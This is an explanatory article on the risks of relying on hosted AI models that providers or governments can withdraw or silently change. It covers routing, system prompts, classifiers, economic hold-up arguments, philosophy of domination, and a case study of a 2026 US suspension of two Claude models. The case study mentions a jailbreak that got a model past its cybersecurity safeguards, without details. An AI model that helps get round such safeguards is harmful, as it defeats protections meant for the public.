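# Dependence on AI Systems Whose Providers Can Withdraw or Change Them

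## What it means to depend on AI that someone else controls

Most people who use artificial intelligence reach it over the internet. They type into an app such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, and computers in a data centre produce the reply. The company that runs the AI model and sells or gives access to it is the provider. A hosted model is one that runs on the provider's or a cloud company's computers and is used over the internet. Its users own no part of it. The provider can end their access or change what the model outputs without telling them, and in some circumstances a government can make the provider do either.

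People have long relied on services that others run, such as electricity and banking. Hosted AI models are different because people use them for part of their thinking, such as drafting a letter, getting a second opinion on a diagnosis, or writing code for a payroll system. Whether doing much of its thinking this way makes a society more vulnerable depends on what happens when the service stops or changes, and on what people can still do without it.

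Regular use of AI is widespread. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 1 billion at the end of August 2026. The number of distinct people is probably lower. The method OpenAI's researchers described in 2025 counts accounts and browser cookies, so one person with two accounts may count twice, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*. In a European Central Bank survey, 44% of employed respondents in the euro area used AI at least weekly and about 18% used it daily, according to Business Quarter's *Euro area workplace AI adoption reaches 44%* (2026).

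### The path of a single request

Suppose a nurse in Lyon asks Claude, a chatbot made by the US company Anthropic, to explain an unusual set of blood results. Someone else can intervene at seven points between the question and the answer.

The nurse has to log in with an account. Anthropic sets the price and the terms, and can close the account of anyone who breaks them. The account can also affect the answers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) mentions a verification programme that gives life-science professionals looser restrictions on biology questions, so two people may ask the same question and get different answers.

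Providers run several models at once, which differ in ability and cost, and either the user picks one from a menu or the provider's software picks. OpenAI (2025) described a "real-time router" in ChatGPT that sends sensitive parts of a conversation, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a different model. In a statement republished by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, said that the switch happens message by message and that ChatGPT will tell users which model is active when they ask, though they have to think to ask.

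Anthropic's software then places a system prompt before the nurse's words. This is a set of standing instructions that the model receives at the start of every conversation and that the user does not normally see. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, it supplies current information, such as details of the company's products, and encourages certain behaviour, such as discussing topics factually and objectively. Anthropic updates it periodically. For current models, the company publishes one version, which applies to some chats with web search turned off; other chats use unpublished versions. The updates do not affect businesses that connect their own software to Claude through its API (application programming interface, the channel for requests from other programs). Within the apps, though, editing the system prompt is probably the easiest way for a provider to change a model's behaviour,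 since a new sentence can reach a great many conversations at once and needs no retraining.

The request also passes through safety classifiers, small AI models that screen requests for dangerous content. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that Anthropic runs them on every request to its Fable models. They check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that the nurse never typed can set one off. If the biology classifier flags the request, a less capable model, Opus 5, answers instead, and the nurse sees a notice and a label with that model's name. Business software that uses the API receives a refusal code and no answer, unless its developers have set up a switch to another model.

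Anthropic can change what a classifier blocks. When it launched Fable 5, it chose to block almost all biology questions and accepted many false alarms. It retrained the classifier in August 2026 and says this cut biology-related switches by about 85% in testing. It listed interpreting lab results among the everyday tasks that should now get through. The same question from the nurse might therefore have gone to Opus before the update and to Fable after it.

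The answer comes from the weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever holds the weights can run the model. Anthropic does not release Claude's weights, so the nurse cannot keep a copy of the version that worked well last month. Anthropic can retrain, replace or retire that version when it chooses.

The computers that hold the weights may belong to another company, the cloud host. Customers can use Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds or directly from Anthropic, and their choice can affect when changes reach them. The August update took effect on Anthropic's own apps first, with the clouds to follow. The OECD brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* cites an estimate that three companies held 74% of the cloud computing market in 2023.

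All these companies are subject to the law. An export control, a legal restriction on who may receive a technology, can cover access to a running model as well as shipments of goods. In June 2026, US government action suspended access to two Claude models. For the nurse in Lyon, much of the relevant law is foreign. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the European Union relies on non-EU countries for 70% of its cloud computing, and that the United States and China together control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure.

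Lipczynski, an executive at the technology company Origina, writes in *AI vendor dependency is becoming a resilience risk* that every added layer is a potential point of failure. That seems right, but some layers are much easier to work around than others. If Amazon's cloud fails, a customer with the right contracts may be able to use the same Claude model on Google's. Switching clouds would not help the customer avoid the effects of a decision by Anthropic itself, or of a US government order that binds Anthropic.

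### Models that users can run themselves

An open-weight model removes most of these points of control. Its developer publishes the weights, and anyone who has downloaded them can run the model without the developer's continuing consent. The user needs no account, writes the system prompt, and decides whether to run a classifier at all. The model may still refuse certain requests because of its training. The downloaded file doesn't change unless the user alters it. If the developer goes bankrupt, or its government forbids further exports, existing copies still work.

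In exchange, the user has to supply suitable chips, electricity and somebody to keep the system running. The chip market is even more concentrated than cloud computing. By an estimate the OECD cites, NVIDIA accounted for 90% of graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, in 2023. But chips the user already has keep working after their maker stops selling, so losing the supplier affects the user more slowly.

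Many people lack the hardware to run an open-weight model, so they rent access to one from a hosting company. They then depend again on an account, hidden instructions and a cloud host, though they can take the same weights to another host. The OECD credits open-source development with reducing dependence on a limited number of providers, lowering entry costs and putting pressure on prices. It also warns that open models can tie users into a surrounding set of tools that favours a few companies.

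### Outage, withdrawal and silent change

A hosted model can fail its users in three ways.

| Event | What happens | Who can cause it | What the user notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | The service fails, though neither the provider nor a government intended it | The provider or the cloud host, through error or overload; a power or network company; an attacker | An error message, usually at once |
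| Withdrawal | The provider deliberately ends or suspends access | The provider, on its own decision or under a government's orders | A closed account or a missing model, sometimes after a warning |
| Silent change | The outputs change and nobody tells the users | The provider, through the weights, the system prompt, a classifier or the choice of model; a company that builds its product on the model; a government or an insider acting through either | Possibly nothing |

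An outage and a withdrawal look much alike in the first hour. Lipczynski points out that a distant policy decision can have the same operational effect as a hack. But during an outage, the provider's engineers are working to restore the service, so the user can reasonably wait. A withdrawal lasts until whoever ordered it reverses the decision, so waiting may be the wrong plan.

Silent change leaves the service running, and it is harder to say what counts as one. Anthropic's labelled switch from Fable to Opus is a small withdrawal, because the user loses the stronger model for that question and knows it. OpenAI's router, as Turley described it in 2025, is closer to silent change. Some restrictions on Fable 5 at its launch were closer still. Anthropic disclosed in the model's technical documentation, which Willison quotes, that it would limit the model's usefulness for building advanced AI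 systems, and that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Someone who had read this policy still could not know whether it had affected a particular answer. Anthropic's current help page lists requests for help building advanced AI systems among those that cause a visible switch.

### When use becomes vulnerability

Vulnerability here means how much damage one of these events would do, regardless of how likely it is. The damage depends on how much relies on the system, how good the fallback is, and how long it takes to replace the system. A fallback is whatever the user can turn to when the AI is gone, such as their own skill, other staff, older software or another model.

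For an outage or a withdrawal these combine roughly as a product. Let D be the value of the work that passes through the system each day, F the share of that value that the fallback can still deliver, and T the number of days until a replacement is running. Then

loss ≈ D × (1 − F) × T.

Suppose an office does £10,000 of work a day through a hosted model, and the provider withdraws it. If staff can keep 80% of the work going by hand and the office switches to another provider in five days, it loses about £10,000. If they can manage only 20% and the switch takes thirty days, it loses £240,000, even though the office used AI just as much beforehand. This calculation is crude because it treats each lost day as equally bad, which would be wrong for a hospital, where an hour's delay can do permanent harm.

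It also fits silent changes poorly. A user who doesn't know the outputs have changed has no reason to switch to the fallback, so even a good fallback helps little, and T has to include the time until somebody notices the change.

F can fall even while the AI is working perfectly. For most people, much of the fallback is their own skill, which they may lose through lack of practice (deskilling) or never acquire because AI did the work during their training (never-skilling).

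A person can use a tool often without depending on it. An accountant may use a pocket calculator every few minutes, but a phone can do the same sums, a new calculator costs a few pounds, and the manufacturer cannot remotely disable the old one or change how it calculates. By contrast, an importer who uses a hosted model only once a month, to fill in customs forms in a language that nobody at the firm reads, depends on it almost entirely for that task.

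Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, distinguish overreliance from overdependence. Overreliance is a failure of judgement in a particular instance, such as accepting a wrong answer. Overdependence is a lasting pattern in which people substitute the system for their own judgement and learning. Each can arise without the other. Overdependence is what matters when a system is withdrawn, since a person might check every answer carefully and still be unable to produce one alone. They accept that losing speed at mental arithmetic to calculators may matter little, because the tool is very reliable, the skill is narrow and mistakes usually do little harm. They think language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, put a wider set of abilities at risk, including reasoning and writing, and are less reliable than calculators.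 This is an argument about what could happen, and it needs evidence from people who have lost the tool.

Widespread use of AI doesn't necessarily mean heavy dependence on it. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports on a US survey in which 45.2% of employed adults used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) for work in May 2026, up from 40.7% in November 2025. Its use accounted for only 6.3% of total work hours. The share of work hours is a better guide to dependence than the share of users, but it can also mislead, because it averages people who hardly use AI with people who use it all day, and because an automated step that takes seconds may hold up a whole process when it fails.

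How long it takes to replace a provider depends partly on how many there are to choose from. The OECD counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. Eight had a model at the frontier, meaning the best performance available at a given price, up from two about three years earlier. Developers tend to stay at the frontier for only a few months. The OECD still describes the market as "highly oligopolistic", meaning that a few firms dominate it. Consumers have spread out somewhat. According to data cited by Fortune (2026), ChatGPT's share of the market for chatbot apps fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, while Gemini's rose from 14.7% to 25.2%. The wider choice should make it easier to replace any one company, but it helps less when the problem is with a government, because the overwhelming majority of leading models come from the United States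 or China.

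## Theoretical arguments that dependence creates vulnerability, and the replies

Economists, political scientists and philosophers developed most of the arguments about dependence before hosted models existed. Some of these arguments concern what happens when a supplier stops supplying, while others concern what a supplier can do to its customers even when the service is working normally.

### An invented worker

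Suppose a worker produces 100 units a day without AI and 150 with a hosted model. After years of relying on the model, the worker is out of practice and can produce only 80 a day without it. These numbers are made up, and experiments are needed to measure how much skill people really lose. For now, suppose the model is free.

Let p be the share of days on which the worker has no access. Then

average output = 150 × (1 − p) + 80 × p = 150 − 70p.

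A worker who never adopted AI produces 100 units every day. Adoption therefore lowers average output only if p is greater than 5/7, meaning access fails on more than 71% of days, and a service that unreliable would have no customers. If access fails on 5% of days, which would still be a poor record, average output is 146.5 units. Judged on average output alone, the worry about dependence looks greatly exaggerated.

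But suppose the worker runs an emergency dispatch desk, which needs at least 90 units a day to answer every call. Before adoption, the worker produced 100. During a cutoff, the worker produces only 80, so some calls go unanswered. Four days without access in a year would lower the daily average by less than one unit, but on each of those days the desk would miss calls that it would have answered before adoption.

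A threshold like this matters much less when the work can wait. On a normal day the worker produces 60 units more than the 90 required, and without the model the worker falls 10 short. One normal day's surplus would therefore cover six days without the model if the worker could store it. A firm that writes training manuals can do roughly that, but a dispatch desk has to handle calls as they come in.

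It also matters whether workers lose access at the same time. Suppose a hundred such workers can cover for one another and together need to produce 9,000 units a day. Each loses access on 5% of days. If their bad days fall independently, about five are without the model on a typical day, and the group still produces about 14,650 units. Output would drop below 9,000 only if at least 86 lost access on the same day, which would practically never happen. If all hundred use one provider and lose it together, output falls to 8,000 on one day in twenty, although the long-run average is still 14,650. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a study of possible routes to catastrophe, likewise argue that if essential institutions share models or infrastructure, their failures may become correlated.

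### Hold-up and switching costs

The skill loss also lets the provider charge more. A worker who can still produce 100 units a day alone gains 50 from the model, and would give it up at any higher price. Once unaided output has fallen to 80, the gain is 70, so the most the provider can charge rises from 50 to 70 units a day. At a price of 70, even if service is never interrupted, the worker keeps 80 units, 20 fewer than before adopting AI, and would gain nothing by leaving.

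Economists use the term hold-up for a situation in which one party makes an investment that is worth much more inside a particular relationship than outside it, and the other party can then demand better terms. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, the economist Williamson (2009) looked back on the theory behind hold-up. A central idea is what he called the "fundamental transformation", in which a buyer who could once choose among many sellers ends up having to deal with one. In a profile of Williamson by the bank UBS, his fellow laureate Oliver Hart explains this with a coal mine. Many power companies could build a plant beside the mine, so at first they compete. Once one company has built there, it and the mine have to deal with each other.

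In Hart's story both sides are stuck, but an AI provider is usually freer than its customer because its data centre can serve someone else. Williamson proposed that the parties foresee the problem and protect themselves, for example by merging or by signing a long contract that penalises bad behaviour. This works best when people know they are making an investment, as a power company does when it builds a plant. The worker's skill fades gradually and nobody signs anything, so people could easily miss the time when a protective contract was still cheap.

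Businesses also make more visible investments. *Going Headless?* (2026) applies Williamson's argument to specialist firms that sell through an orchestrator, an AI platform that passes parts of a user's request to other companies' software. Such a firm may rebuild its product around one platform's data formats, identity checks and rankings. The platform's owner may then be able to change the economics of the deal without renegotiating the main contract.

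Economists have also studied switching costs, the costs of moving from one supplier to another. Farrell and Klemperer's *Coordination and Lock-In* (2006) explains that these costs give vendors market power over customers who have already bought. Vendors anticipate this, so they compete for new customers with introductory offers and price wars. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) applies this work to AI and describes the pattern as "invest then harvest".

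In the example, a provider might give the model away for two years and then charge 70 units a day for the next five. The worker gains 50 units a day for two years and loses 20 a day for five, so breaks even. A worker who understood this at the start may have little to complain about. A trainee who arrives in the third year and never learns to work unaided pays the high price without having had the two free years.

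Charging for the model also lowers the reassuring threshold of 5/7. If the provider charges c units for each day the service runs, adoption stops being worthwhile once the share of lost days reaches (50 − c) / (70 − c).

| Price per day of service | Share of days without access at which adoption stops paying |
|---|---|
| 0 | 71% |
| 20 | 60% |
| 40 | 33% |
| 45 | 20% |
| 49 | 5% |
| 50 or more | Adoption does not pay even with perfect service |

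The less a worker pays for the model relative to its full value, the worse the service they can tolerate. The case for vulnerability rests on critical thresholds, simultaneous failure and bargaining power, with very little support from average output.

### Chokepoints between states

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue that many international networks grow lopsided because newcomers connect to the hubs that already have the most connections. They are responding to the view that trade makes countries depend on one another about equally, which gives each a reason for restraint. A state with legal authority over a hub can spy on what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or deny others the use of it (the "chokepoint effect"), if it has suitable laws and agencies at home.

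One of their main cases is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries the messages banks use to arrange cross-border payments. In 2012, after pressure from the United States and a decision by the European Union, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks, which had no comparable network to use instead.

Hosted models fit this account in some ways. Requests from around the world pass through a few companies' computers, many of them under American jurisdiction, so the government that can order a cutoff may also be able to demand records. But the fit is imperfect, because a bank needs SWIFT only because other banks use it, whereas a law firm can switch from Claude to Gemini without asking its clients to switch. The chokepoint argument seems stronger for the cloud services and chips that the models run on, which have few suppliers because alternatives cost so much to build.

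Farrell and Newman's argument also shows a weakness in the arithmetic above, which treats p as a matter of chance. A government that uses access as a weapon chooses when to withdraw it. It could leave the dispatch desk alone for years and then cut it off during a crisis, when falling short of 90 units would do the most damage. A long record of reliable service is therefore weak evidence that this won't happen.

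### Power that nobody has used

The philosopher Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) offers an argument that applies even if the probability of interference is zero. Pettit describes a slave whose master is kind and never interferes. The familiar view that freedom is the absence of interference implies that this slave is free, which Pettit finds absurd. He defines freedom as non-domination, and holds that one person dominates another if they can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the person who interferes to take account of the other's interests and opinions.

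A provider that can close an account at will, without notice or appeal, seems to have the capacity for arbitrary interference that Pettit calls domination. On his view, that capacity would already wrong the customer, even if the provider never closed the account.

One objection is that a shop that declines to sell you something hasn't interfered with you, because it has left you as you were. Pettit allows that a refusal can sometimes count as interference, and gives the case of a pharmacist who, for no good reason, won't sell a medicine that someone urgently needs. When access ends, a worker who can produce 100 units unaided loses a convenience, but the dispatcher who can manage only 80 is much closer to the pharmacist's customer. So the same clause in the terms of service may put one user under the provider's power and not another.

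A provider's good intentions would not remove the domination. Enforceable notice periods or a right of appeal might remove it, because they would stop the provider's power from being arbitrary. An easy exit to another supplier might also remove it. Customers do not always get such protections. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of AI supply chains, warns that model providers can use opaque or non-negotiable terms that disclaim responsibility and leave customers with the risk.

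The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reject Pettit's starting point, holding that power restricts freedom only to the extent that its holder is likely to use it. On their view, a very unlikely cutoff takes away very little freedom. Thomas Simpson, in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017), adds that if mere capacity were enough, nobody could ever be free, since a large enough group of neighbours could always gang up on anyone. A reader who accepts these objections will not think that a provider wrongs its users merely by being able to withdraw a system.

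Part of Pettit's argument holds despite these replies. He points out that people who live under someone else's power tend to flatter that person and avoid giving offence. A newspaper that edits every story with one company's model might cover that company less critically, even if nobody has threatened it. Dependence would then cause a harm that records of outages and withdrawals don't show.

### Tools as part of the mind

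Andy Clark and David Chalmers's *The Extended Mind* (1998) describes two people on their way to the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he carries everywhere. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, and that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked. They argue that something outside the head is part of the mind if it plays the role that a mental process would play inside the head.

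Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook as part of his mind because it is a constant in his life, he can consult it without difficulty, and he automatically trusts what he finds there. He also accepted each entry when he wrote it down, though they are less sure that this condition is necessary. They do not claim that every reference book is part of its reader's mind.

If someone secretly changed 53rd Street to 51st in Otto's notebook, Otto would go to the wrong street. On Clark and Chalmers's account, that person would have altered one of Otto's beliefs. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with a person's surroundings may in some cases matter morally as much as interfering with the person. A provider that silently changes an assistant on which someone constantly relies could be interfering with that user in the same way.

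Most use of chatbots probably doesn't meet Clark and Chalmers's conditions for a tool to count as part of someone's mind. Otto wrote his notebook himself, but a chatbot writes sentences its user has never seen, and a careful user does not accept them automatically. An assistant that stores years of someone's notes and plans comes closer to meeting the conditions. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object more generally that a tool can interact closely with a mind without being part of it.

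If people form beliefs by asking a model, someone who changes the model may change their beliefs, whether or not the model counts as part of their minds. How far this happens is an empirical question. The dispatch desk calculation omits this effect, since the desk could go on handling 150 units a day while its advice to callers got worse.

### The AI Lock-In argument

In the 2026 conference paper *Position: AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared*, Kim, Lee and colleagues define AI Lock-In as excessive reliance on AI that leads to deskilling, reduces people's capacity to function independently, and makes whole systems vulnerable when AI becomes unavailable or compromised. They argue that it is already emerging among individuals, societies and nations, and that service disruptions or geopolitical conflict could make it much worse. They call for preparation at each level before the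 dependence becomes irreversible.

This problem differs from lock-in as economists use the word. Farrell and Klemperer write about customers who find it costly to move from one vendor to another. By that standard, a worker who could change providers in an afternoon has no lock-in. But if the job requires 90 units and the worker produces only 80 without AI, Kim and colleagues would still see a vulnerability, because being able to switch helps only while some provider is available.

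They support the argument with detailed scenarios, from the decay of one person's skills to failures of national infrastructure. Scenarios can show that a chain of events is coherent, but not how likely it is. The claim that lock-in is already emerging needs evidence from real workplaces. In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) built a mathematical model linking capability to delegation to predict when a loss of capability becomes catastrophic. They found a critical capability threshold in the model.

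Kim and colleagues also call the problem underexplored. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) provides some support. Its search of titles and abstracts from several leading AI conferences between 2022 and 2025 found no papers on deskilling. In 2025, only 10 of about 18,000 papers dealt with threats to cognition or mental health. But a keyword search will miss papers that use other words, and much research on skill loss appears in medical and educational journals. The idea is also familiar to people who write about AI risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), lists "enfeeblement" through overdependence among the risks that arise as AI spreads through society.

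### "All specialisation creates dependence"

Adam Smith observed in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that even a day labourer's coarse woollen coat was the joint work of a great many people, including shepherds, dyers and weavers. Hardly anyone in a rich country today could grow enough food to feed themselves for a year. A surgeon who can't grow wheat has not made a mistake, because she spent the time learning surgery instead. Specialisation can also make people safer. A village that grows all its own food may starve after one bad harvest, whereas a trading town can buy grain from elsewhere. On this view, the worker's fall from 100 units to 80 is an ordinary drawback of getting better tools, and the same objection would apply to tractors.

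This reply is easily the stronger argument if average output is what matters. It is also fairly strong if the concern is meeting a threshold, because a worker who produces 50 extra units a day can use some of them to maintain a reserve, such as a retired dispatcher on standby.

The comparison with ordinary division of labor is weaker when it comes to simultaneous failure. When surgeons stopped growing wheat, many farmers still grew it, and their bad years did not all coincide. If a hundred dispatchers hand the same task to one model, the workforce may lose the skill entirely, and eventually there will be no retired dispatchers left who can help. Ibrahim and colleagues add that the abilities at risk are connected, so people may lose practice at writing and, at the same time, at the critical reasoning they need to check a model's work.

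Electricity is a better precedent for the reply than wheat. Whole regions depend on one grid, electricity is expensive to store, and everyone on the grid can lose power at once. Very few people conclude they should live without electricity, but hospitals keep generators and governments regulate the prices that network companies charge. Societies have accepted dependence on electricity while dealing with the thresholds and the bargaining power separately, and they could do the same with AI.

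### "Competition disciplines providers"

Suppose an equally good rival charges 10 units a day, and the cost of switching, spread over the time the worker expects to stay, adds another 5. The present provider can then charge at most 15. This limit is the same whether the worker's unaided output is 100 or 80, because the worker would switch to the rival rather than work unaided. The hold-up argument therefore fails if switching is cheap, since competition keeps the provider's price close to the rival's.

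There are good reasons to think that switching providers is often easy. According to *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026), AI infrastructure generally ties a firm down less than ordinary business software does, since several providers offer comparable abilities and the firm can take its code elsewhere. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) points to gateways, software that lets a company send requests to any of several models. *Coordination and Lock-In* strengthens the reply by arguing that competition to win customers in the first place can adequately replace ordinary competition, and can even be fiercer.

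Businesses that have built a lot around one model have a harder time switching. *The Inference Bottleneck* also notes that many corporate customers come to depend on one provider even in a market with several. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists some of the things they would have to redo, such as access permissions, prompt libraries, and tests that fit a particular model's behaviour. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* adds retraining staff, and suggests that the burden may deter even well-resourced organisations.

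*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* also cites an estimate that the world's AI economy would gain roughly $25 billion a year if users moved more of their work to open models. Lock-in may not account for all of that sum, because customers may be paying partly for better reliability. The same analysis concludes that switching costs can slow a move to cheaper models but won't stop it if the price gap is large enough. An ordinary chatbot user is probably in a similar position to the worker who pays 15, while a company with years of customised software could be paying much more.

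Switching costs can weaken competition over quality as well as price. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* presents a model in which they make monitoring less effective, because a customer who finds a fault but can't easily leave puts less pressure on the vendor to fix it. Farrell and Klemperer think firms probably make their products incompatible too often, and they favour public policy that promotes compatibility.

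Having several providers also helps with simultaneous failure, even if nobody switches. If the hundred workers are split evenly among five providers, each of which fails independently on 5% of days, the group can lose four providers at once and still produce 9,400 units. It falls short only if all five fail on the same day, which would happen about once in three million days.

That figure holds only if the providers fail independently. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) warns that models which look like alternatives may depend on the same cloud provider, chip supplier or distribution platform. If all five providers rent from a cloud that fails on one day in a hundred, the workers fall short at least that often. An order from a government with authority over all five would have the same effect, even if the companies competed fiercely.

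### "Cutting off customers is bad business"

If a provider that charges 40 units a day refuses to serve the worker, it loses those 40 each day, less whatever it saves in running costs, while the worker's income falls by 30, from 110 to 80. The provider may therefore lose more than the customer, and its potential loss grows with its price. Refusing service could also put its business with other customers at risk. The economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler, in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), showed that a seller has reason to keep its promises when the profit from future business exceeds the one-off gain from breaking them. AI companies that hope to sell to hospitals and banks for decades have a lot of future business to lose.

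This is a strong reason to doubt that a provider would withdraw service from its paying customers on a whim. It protects a single customer less well, because one account is a tiny part of revenue for a company with a million accounts, even if the customer's whole business may depend on it. The loss of 30 units also leaves out the harm to the people who called the dispatch desk and got no answer. The provider bears none of that harm unless a court or a contract makes it pay.

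The reply is weaker when someone other than the provider makes the decision. The officials behind a government order, such as the one that suspended two Claude models in June 2026, do not bear the provider's loss of revenue. Some cutoffs may also increase trust, as when a provider closes the account of someone using a model to plan an attack.

The reputation argument is weakest when customers cannot detect a change. Klein and Leffler's mechanism works only if customers find out that the seller has broken a promise. If a provider saves money by routing questions to a cheaper model and nobody can tell, the provider loses neither revenue nor trust.

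### How experts rated overreliance

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 AI experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings anonymously, read one another's reasons, and can then revise their ratings. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

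Overreliance ranked eighth when the experts chose the three risks that most concerned them over the next five years, but only 20th by expected severity. Part of the gap may arise because everyone chose their top concerns from the full list, while experts rated severity only in areas they claimed to know, which for 111 of them included overreliance. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may find risks outside their own field more striking, or may care about things that the severity scale does not fully capture.

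The scale does seem a poor fit for this risk. It covers ten kinds of harm, including physical injury, financial loss and damage to democratic norms, but has no category for lost skill. A five-year horizon also captures sudden disasters better than slow decline. One expert wrote that overreliance "evolves silently and becomes self-reinforcing", which would make it hard to see in any five-year period.

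Overreliance's 20th place also doesn't show how the experts rated dependence on providers, because the study's definition of overreliance includes emotional attachment to chatbots and unsafe use in medical emergencies but doesn't mention a provider withdrawing its service. Concentration of power among the owners of AI systems was a separate risk, and an expert who worried about providers' bargaining power could reasonably have counted it there. That risk ranked fourth by severity. The experts gave it an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies took no further measures, where catastrophic could mean more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

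The probabilities deserve less weight than the rankings. On average, the experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, even if governments and companies took sensible precautions. Saeri and colleagues caution that the participants are specialists in AI risk with no proven record as forecasters, that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. If the experts tended to exaggerate, all 24 numbers would be too high, but their order might be much the same. The order is still uncertain, because different groups of experts rated different risks.

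A panel like this can show which dangers informed people take seriously and why they disagree, but not how often access fails or how far a dispatcher's output drops when it does. The experts also gave their last answers about seven months before the suspension of the Claude models, so they couldn't consider that case when judging dependence.

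## Cases in which access was withdrawn

On June 12, 2026, an order from the US government led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for all customers worldwide. The research firm Gartner, quoted in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, called it the first time a government had blocked an AI model that customers were already using. Both sides have since given their accounts and the wording of the order is public, so users' actual and predicted losses can be examined fairly closely.

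### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme for defensive cybersecurity.

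At 5:21pm Eastern Time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), required Anthropic, until further notice, to obtain a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the export rules define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, or any organisation incorporated outside the US. The order therefore covered a Canadian in Toronto, a Canadian on a temporary visa in Texas, and some of Anthropic's own staff. Because Anthropic had no licence, the requirement was in practice an immediate ban.

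Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners inside the United States. Many requests also arrive through other companies' software, with a key that identifies the company but not the user. Within hours, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover.

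According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had reported a way to make Fable 5 do some cybersecurity work that its safeguards should have blocked. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein gives the government's side, as described by the former White House AI adviser David Sacks. Sacks said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that Anthropic had refused, and that the order was a last resort.

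Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said it did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. After two weeks of testing, it reported that every other model it tried, including much weaker ones, could match the most worrying result in Amazon's report. It also said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department, agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

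These are a company's tests of its own product, so they deserve some caution, but the government offered less evidence. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the same testing centre that Anthropic cites in its defence. *Who pulls the plug* (2026), a commentary by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, finds a weakness in Anthropic's position too, because the company had described models of this class as exceptionally dangerous and then said that the ability on display was commonplace. Both claims could be true if the jailbreak gave access to only a small part of what the model could do, as Anthropic maintains.

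Access returned in stages. On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter that let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to its own foreign employees and to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The list included over 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 stayed blocked. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic had trained a stricter safety classifier, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own apps on July 1. It returned to the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds soon after, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

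The length of the cutoff depended on the user. Ordinary customers lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days, while approved American organisations could regain access to Mythos 5 after 14 days. Anthropic's foreign partners in Project Glasswing were still waiting for access on June 30, when the company said it was working with the government to extend it to them.

### What users fell back on and what they lost

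Lutnick's letter named two models, so every other Claude model kept running. Most people who lost Fable 5 could go back to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic offered through the same account. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so they were largely back to what they had used the week before.

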